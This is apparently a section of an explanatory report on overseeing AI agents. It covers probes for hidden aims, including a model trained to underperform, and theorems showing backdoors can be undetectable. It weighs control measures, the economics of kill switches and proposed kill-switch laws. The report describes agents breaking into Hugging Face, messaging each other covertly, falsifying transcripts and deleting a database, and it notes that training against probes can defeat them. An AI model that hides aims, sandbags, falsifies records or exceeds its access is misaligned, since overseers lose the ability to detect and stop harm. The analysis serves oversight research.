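Planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that a short, narrow course of training changes a small and readable part of what a model represents. An aim that grew gradually over the whole of training might be spread much more widely. Success also depends on how the aim was planted. Across all the tools, the investigating agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 hidden behaviours were the same. Given that variation,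 we can't assume that either figure applies to an aim that wasn't planted.

Planted aims may in some respects be harder to find than aims that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to work out when or how to underperform. A model that had to plan its own deception might represent the plan in a way a probe could recognise. Commercial developers also put great effort into making their models sound friendly and honest, which could make a commercial model's words less informative than a test model's, and its activations more useful by comparison.

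The results of inspection can also depend on what the model itself represents as true. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their method on eight models with planted goals. On five of them, it ranked a false denial above a true one at least 90% of the time, but on a model trained to underperform at maths, it did so only 63% of the time. The researchers give evidence that this model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal. The figure rose to 93% when the model's input included an example of its own underperformance.

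Another of their models recommended a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only to customers on a business plan. When the model was told in its instructions that the customer was on a business plan, the probe caught 94% of its false denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. When it was told that the customer was on a free plan, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

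This is a serious weakness for someone deciding whether to release a model. If developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, a clean probe result should lower their estimate to about 0.7% at the first detection rate, but leave it at 10% at the second. They can't tell which rate applies unless they already know what triggers the aim.

Probes may not have been needed to interrogate these eight models. The researchers' probe had a median score of 90.8%, while comparing how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about its honesty had a median of 91.3%. The probe had a clearer advantage when it monitored agents at work.

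### What the theorems on backdoors rule out

A backdoor is a hidden response to a secret trigger, like Cedar's password. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that someone who controls the training of certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even if the tester can examine every weight. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some mathematical problems would take any computer too long to solve.

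The theorem rules out a method guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model, but leaves open whether a method could find most of them. Its strongest version covers much simpler systems than today's language models. The theorem also concerns backdoors that a skilled person hides deliberately, and does not imply that ordinary training would produce one by accident.

An overseer who distrusts the people who trained a model therefore can't clear it by inspection alone. Simpler concealment may also work. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training models against probes because earlier research had shown that such training can defeat the probes. Developers who train a model until a probe stops reacting therefore risk the same outcome as those who penalise suspicious written reasoning.

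### What a reading has to prove

Suppose a probe suggests that a model has a harmful aim, but the model has done nothing wrong. Stopping it would be a precaution, so the right standard of evidence depends on how bad it would be to stop a harmless model or to leave a harmful one running. A court, by contrast, would want near certainty before convicting a person on such evidence.

Let q be the probability of such a reading if the model has the aim, and f the probability if it doesn't. The reading multiplies the odds that the model has the aim by q/f. By the earlier calculation, a reading justifies stopping a single run in example A if it is at least about twice as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one, and even a mediocre probe can meet that standard.

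Suppose that withdrawing a model altogether would lose 10,000 days of work, and that a hidden aim would do damage equivalent to a million days of work. The company should then withdraw the model if the probability of a hidden aim is above about 1%. If the company initially put that probability at 0.1%, a probe's reading would justify withdrawal only if it were at least about ten times as likely with the aim as without it. For a probe that detects 94% of hidden aims and has a 2% false alarm rate, that ratio is 47. A positive reading would raise the probability to about 4.5%, so the company should withdraw the model even though it is probably harmless.

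This result depends heavily on the estimated false alarm rate. If harmless models of this kind set off the probe 20% of the time, the same reading raises the probability to only 0.47%, and withdrawal isn't justified. The company therefore has to show that harmless explanations are unlikely, which is different from showing that the model is harmful. It can check whether the probe also reacts to the model's harmless work, whether some habit of style explains the reading, and whether suppressing the pattern changes what the model does. Repeating the same reading proves little, because if the probe is reacting to a habit such as overusing double negatives, it will give the same false alarm every time.

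Pausing the model while the company makes these checks requires much less evidence than withdrawal does. If the pause loses 100 days of work and has a one in ten chance of exposing a real aim in time, it is worthwhile when the probability of the aim is above about 0.1%. Both readings above meet that standard, including the one that doesn't justify withdrawal.

Getting people to act on evidence from a model's internals may be the hardest part. A commenter on Nanda's post doubts that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence, and the blue team in the AISI game didn't even convince itself. A developer can make this easier by deciding in advance which readings will lead to a pause, and what innocent explanation someone must find before the model runs again.

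## Limits on unobserved action and the decision to stop

Some harmful runs will get past any monitors and probes an overseer uses, and others will be discovered only after the damage has begun. Developers can reduce that damage with control measures, which are permission limits, approval steps and monitors that aim to keep an agent safe even if it is untrustworthy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes twelve AI companies' published policies for dealing with severe risks, which combine information security, safeguards on released models and accountability practices. After the July incident, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger monitoring, security and incident response, and listed weak access controls among the problems that have persisted for decades.

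Apart from monitoring, four measures bear directly on an off switch:

- Restricted permissions: the agent can reach only the files, accounts and networks that its task needs.
- Human approval: the agent waits for a person's agreement before it takes a step that nobody can undo.
- Delays: an action such as a payment takes effect only after a waiting period, during which someone can cancel it.
- Staged release: the developer starts with a few users or small jobs, and expands if nothing goes wrong.

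In the earlier calculation, restricted permissions reduce L, the damage a harmful run can do. The other measures mostly reduce d, the share of the damage that happens before the stop.

### Damage before detection

In example B, one run in a hundred does damage worth 500 days' work, and a company needs a detection rate of about 80% before the agent is worth running. If restricted permissions cap the damage at 50 days' work, a monitor that catches only half of all harmful runs makes the agent and its switch worth 0.73 days' work per run, the same as a 95% detection rate without the cap. The monitor misses ten times as many harmful runs, but each one does a tenth of the damage. An overseer who can't improve a poor monitor may therefore do just as well by limiting the damage the agent can do.

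Unlike delays or staged release, restricted permissions work even when nobody ever notices the harm. But an agent with less access can do less work, and the cap has to hold. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their agents had no internet access. If the cap in this example fails in more than about a third of harmful runs, the company should keep the agent off, but it will keep running the agent if it doesn't know about the failures. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories locked things down quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

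Still, a limit makes detection easier. A monitor may struggle to tell whether an odd command is harmful, but if an agent is supposed to have no internet access, any connection is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. So are messages between agents that are supposed to work alone. OpenAI's responders saw such messages in June but let the run continue.

Delays help when harm would otherwise happen faster than people can react. In example A, a switch with 95% detection is worth only 0.085 if 80% of the damage comes before the stop. A waiting period that cut this share to 20% would raise the value to 0.37, so it would be worthwhile if it lost less than about 0.28 of a day's work per run. But the delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice and respond. On 19 July OpenAI took about five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first stops, so a one-hour delay would have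 run out long before then. A delay also only postpones the harm if nobody checks the pending actions.

Staged release works similarly. If a developer gives an agent to 100 of its 10,000 customers for a month, and someone finds a fault in that month, the other 9,900 never encounter it. A fault that takes a year to appear may still reach all 10,000. Small trials can also miss problems that arise only when many agents run together. A trial of one agent would not have shown OpenAI that its agents would set up a message board.

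### When approval helps

An agent that takes 500 actions a day can't ask a person to approve each one, because at three minutes per request the approver would need 25 hours. If only ten of the actions are irreversible, approving those takes half an hour, which leaves the approver time to think about each.

Approval works well when a person can see from the action itself that it would be a mistake. An alarm would have come too late to save PocketOS's database, but someone asked to approve the command might well have refused it, even without knowing the agent's reasons.

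Requiring approval helps much less when the approver can't judge the action. Suppose an agent works for six hours on a fault in a large program, then asks permission to install a three-line change. The approver can check that the agent is allowed to make such changes, but may not be able to tell what this one does. Approving every request would prevent no harm, and refusing at random would block useful work too. Approval may even make harm less likely to be detected, if colleagues take it as evidence that somebody has checked the work.

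An overseer can rely less on an agent's explanations by approving only what the agent presents in a checkable form, such as a list of the files it will delete or the result of a trial on a copy of the system. This takes more work, and it will not reveal a weakness that the trial doesn't trigger.

### Reversible actions and reversible stops

An overseer who can undo an agent's actions can wait longer to stop it. Suppose the agent in example A does 80% of its damage before it stops, but staff can undo three-quarters of that at little expense. Only 20% of the full damage is then permanent, and the switch is worth 0.37, the same as with the delay.

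People can undo an action only if they know it happened, so they need a record that the agent can't alter. OpenAI's agents had falsified at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. People also need backups that the agent can't reach, which PocketOS lacked. Even with both, some harm is permanent, because someone who steals a file and reads it will still know what it contains.

It also helps if people can easily reverse the stop. Suppose a pause loses ten minutes of an eight-hour day, and the check that follows would always expose a harmful run in time. In example A, pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 1 in 24,000, whereas stopping for the whole day is worthwhile only if it is above about 1 in 500. If the check would expose only one harmful run in ten, the threshold for a pause rises to 1 in 2,400, which is still much lower than the threshold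 for a full-day stop. An organisation that can save an agent's state and resume it has less reason to wait for better evidence before stopping it.

### Why organisations wait after an alarm

Many organisations will nevertheless wait for much more evidence than expected value justifies. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall (2026) in *What even is an AI kill switch?* He considers a local switch technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but shutting a system down disrupts operations and hurts the organisation's competitive position.

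The effect of these costs can be large. In example A, an overseer should stop a running agent if the probability of harm exceeds about 0.2%. That assumes that the company suffers all the damage itself and that a stop loses only a day's work. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, or that each stop also delays a product at a further cost of 19 days' work, whether or not the alarm was right. The company's own threshold then changes as follows:

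| | Company bears all the damage | Company bears a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| A stop costs 1 day's work | 0.2% | 2% |
| A stop costs 20 days' work | 4% | 39% |

About 9% of the alarms in example A are correct. The company would still be willing to stop at every alarm if only one of the two changes were made, but with both it gains by ignoring every alarm. This is so even though the switch works, the monitor catches 95% of harmful runs, and everyone affected, taken together, would be better off if the company stopped.

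Competition discourages a company from stopping its system because rivals keep working in the meantime. Legal liability encourages stopping by making the company bear more of the damage. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Such a suit can affect a company's decision only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the company, so opacity weakens this incentive too.

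False alarms also make people reluctant to stop a system. If the alarms in example A are independent, there is a 40% chance that the first ten will all be false, and a team may give up on the monitor before it catches anything. The person on call also faces unequal consequences, because colleagues will notice a needless shutdown by the next morning, but someone who ignores a real alarm may never be asked why the run continued if the harm stays hidden.

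Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use a government kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that even if the US government knew that a system had escaped its operator, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. If the company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Even if the grid supply were cut, on-site backup power might keep the system running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

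Companies can settle some of this before an emergency. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch cannot work without the right policies. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. OpenAI's rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt addresses that problem. A company could also let anyone on call pause an agent without permission, require a senior person's agreement to resume, and judge staff by whether they followed the rule, not by whether the alarm was real.

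### Matching the stop to the incident

Someone who has decided to stop an agent still has to know what to switch off. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explain that whoever orders a shutdown has to use information about the incident to choose the right intervention. That person needs to know where the incident comes from, what would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

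In July the relevant information was split between two companies, because Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI controlled the agents. Checking that a shutdown was complete was also hard, and OpenAI's shutdown on 23 July missed one version of the research model.

The less an overseer knows about an incident, the more it has to switch off to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues compare disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre, and note that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each doing work worth 1 a day, and learns for certain that one of them is about to do damage worth 500. If the company knows which one, it can stop that agent and lose no useful work. If it doesn't, stopping them all for a day loses work worth 999 to prevent damage worth 500, so the company does better to let them run. If logs narrowed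 the search to 100 agents, stopping those would lose only 99 and would be worthwhile. An overseer with a perfect switch may therefore be sure that harm is coming and still not know enough to use the switch well.

### What lawmakers ask for

Lawmakers have mostly focused on ensuring that a switch exists. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) on Lieu's website. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

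Under the sponsor's draft, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. It could order a company to act after any of these "covered incidents":

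- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

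The draft thus requires a means of stopping and defines triggers for a government order, but it doesn't require companies to monitor or understand their systems. One trigger is concealment from a monitoring mechanism, but no clause requires a company to have one. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company that watches its systems less closely will have less to report. Similarly, the usual 15-day deadline in California's current law begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

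The draft also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. A court might decide that the break-in itself happened outside the test, but the wording leaves room to argue that the bill excludes the incident that made it prominent.

Its penalties may not overcome the incentives that Vermeer describes. A company that defied a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. If it earned more than that from the system, it would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines, although the government could also take it to court.

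Governor Gavin Newsom issued California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require an off switch. It also asked for proposals on outside evaluation of AI systems, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order itself does not require a switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch.

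The resulting proposals go further on understanding than the federal bill. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and verified protocols for containing and shutting it down. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. A demonstration might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's shutdown of 23 July. Faster reporting would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI received its alert six days after the break-in ended. Overseers could learn more about a model from independent testing, but auditors can't watch every run and may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under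 soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering what an overseer needs. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 14 leaves the decision to stop to the overseers' judgement. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

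However, these rules don't yet apply, and many agents will fall outside them when they do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026) note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that writes software would usually not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues also judge the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Someone could understand an agent's "capacities and limitations" from a good manual and still not know what it is doing at a given moment.

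| | Means of stopping | Monitoring | Understanding | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | Required | Not required | Not required | Listed incidents, for a government order |
| California's September order | Asks for proposals | Asks for proposals on incident reporting | Asks for proposals on outside evaluation | None |
| California's November proposals | Developers must demonstrate it | Wider and faster incident reporting | Independent testing | An emergency |
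| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required | People must be able to monitor the system | People must understand its capacities and limits | Left to the overseer's judgement |

### Triggers that nobody can list in advance

One objection to asking for more is that lawmakers can't specify every trigger beforehand. OpenAI's trouble began with a note asking for a missing file, which no one would have thought to list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) pointed out that metrics for loss of control did not yet exist.

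The federal draft's numerical trigger is clear, but large losses can fall short of it. A system that does $10,000 of unintended damage to each of 9,000 customers has caused $90 million in losses and does not meet it. The loss-of-control trigger covers far more, but applying it requires knowing what goal the system is pursuing, which an opaque system doesn't reveal. Read literally, it could also cover a lot of trivial misbehaviour. The draft gives more observable examples, such as a system altering its own safety restrictions, and these are probably the most useful part of the definition.

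Supporters of a kill switch can reply that the switch has to come first, because even perfect detection prevents no harm if nobody can stop the system. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch." A local switch is also far easier to build than a good measure of loss of control, and a company that has to maintain a switch must at least find out where its systems run and who can stop them.

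This is a good reason to require a switch by law without waiting for a complete list of triggers, but it gives little reason to expect much from the requirement alone. OpenAI already had a switch in July, so a law requiring one would not have stopped its agents any sooner.

Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by tying triggers to the state of oversight instead of to particular harms. A rule might require a company to pause an agent whenever its monitor stops working, its records are incomplete, or staff can't explain an alert within a fixed time. Nitzberg's suggestion of a signal that data-centre chips must receive every minute to keep running could serve the same purpose, if the signal depended on working monitors. Such a rule would have kept OpenAI from starting its hacking tests without monitors, but it wouldn't help when a working monitor misses the harm. Applying it to an agent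 that runs an electricity network would also be dangerous unless a backup were ready to take over, because stopping the agent could violate the caution condition.
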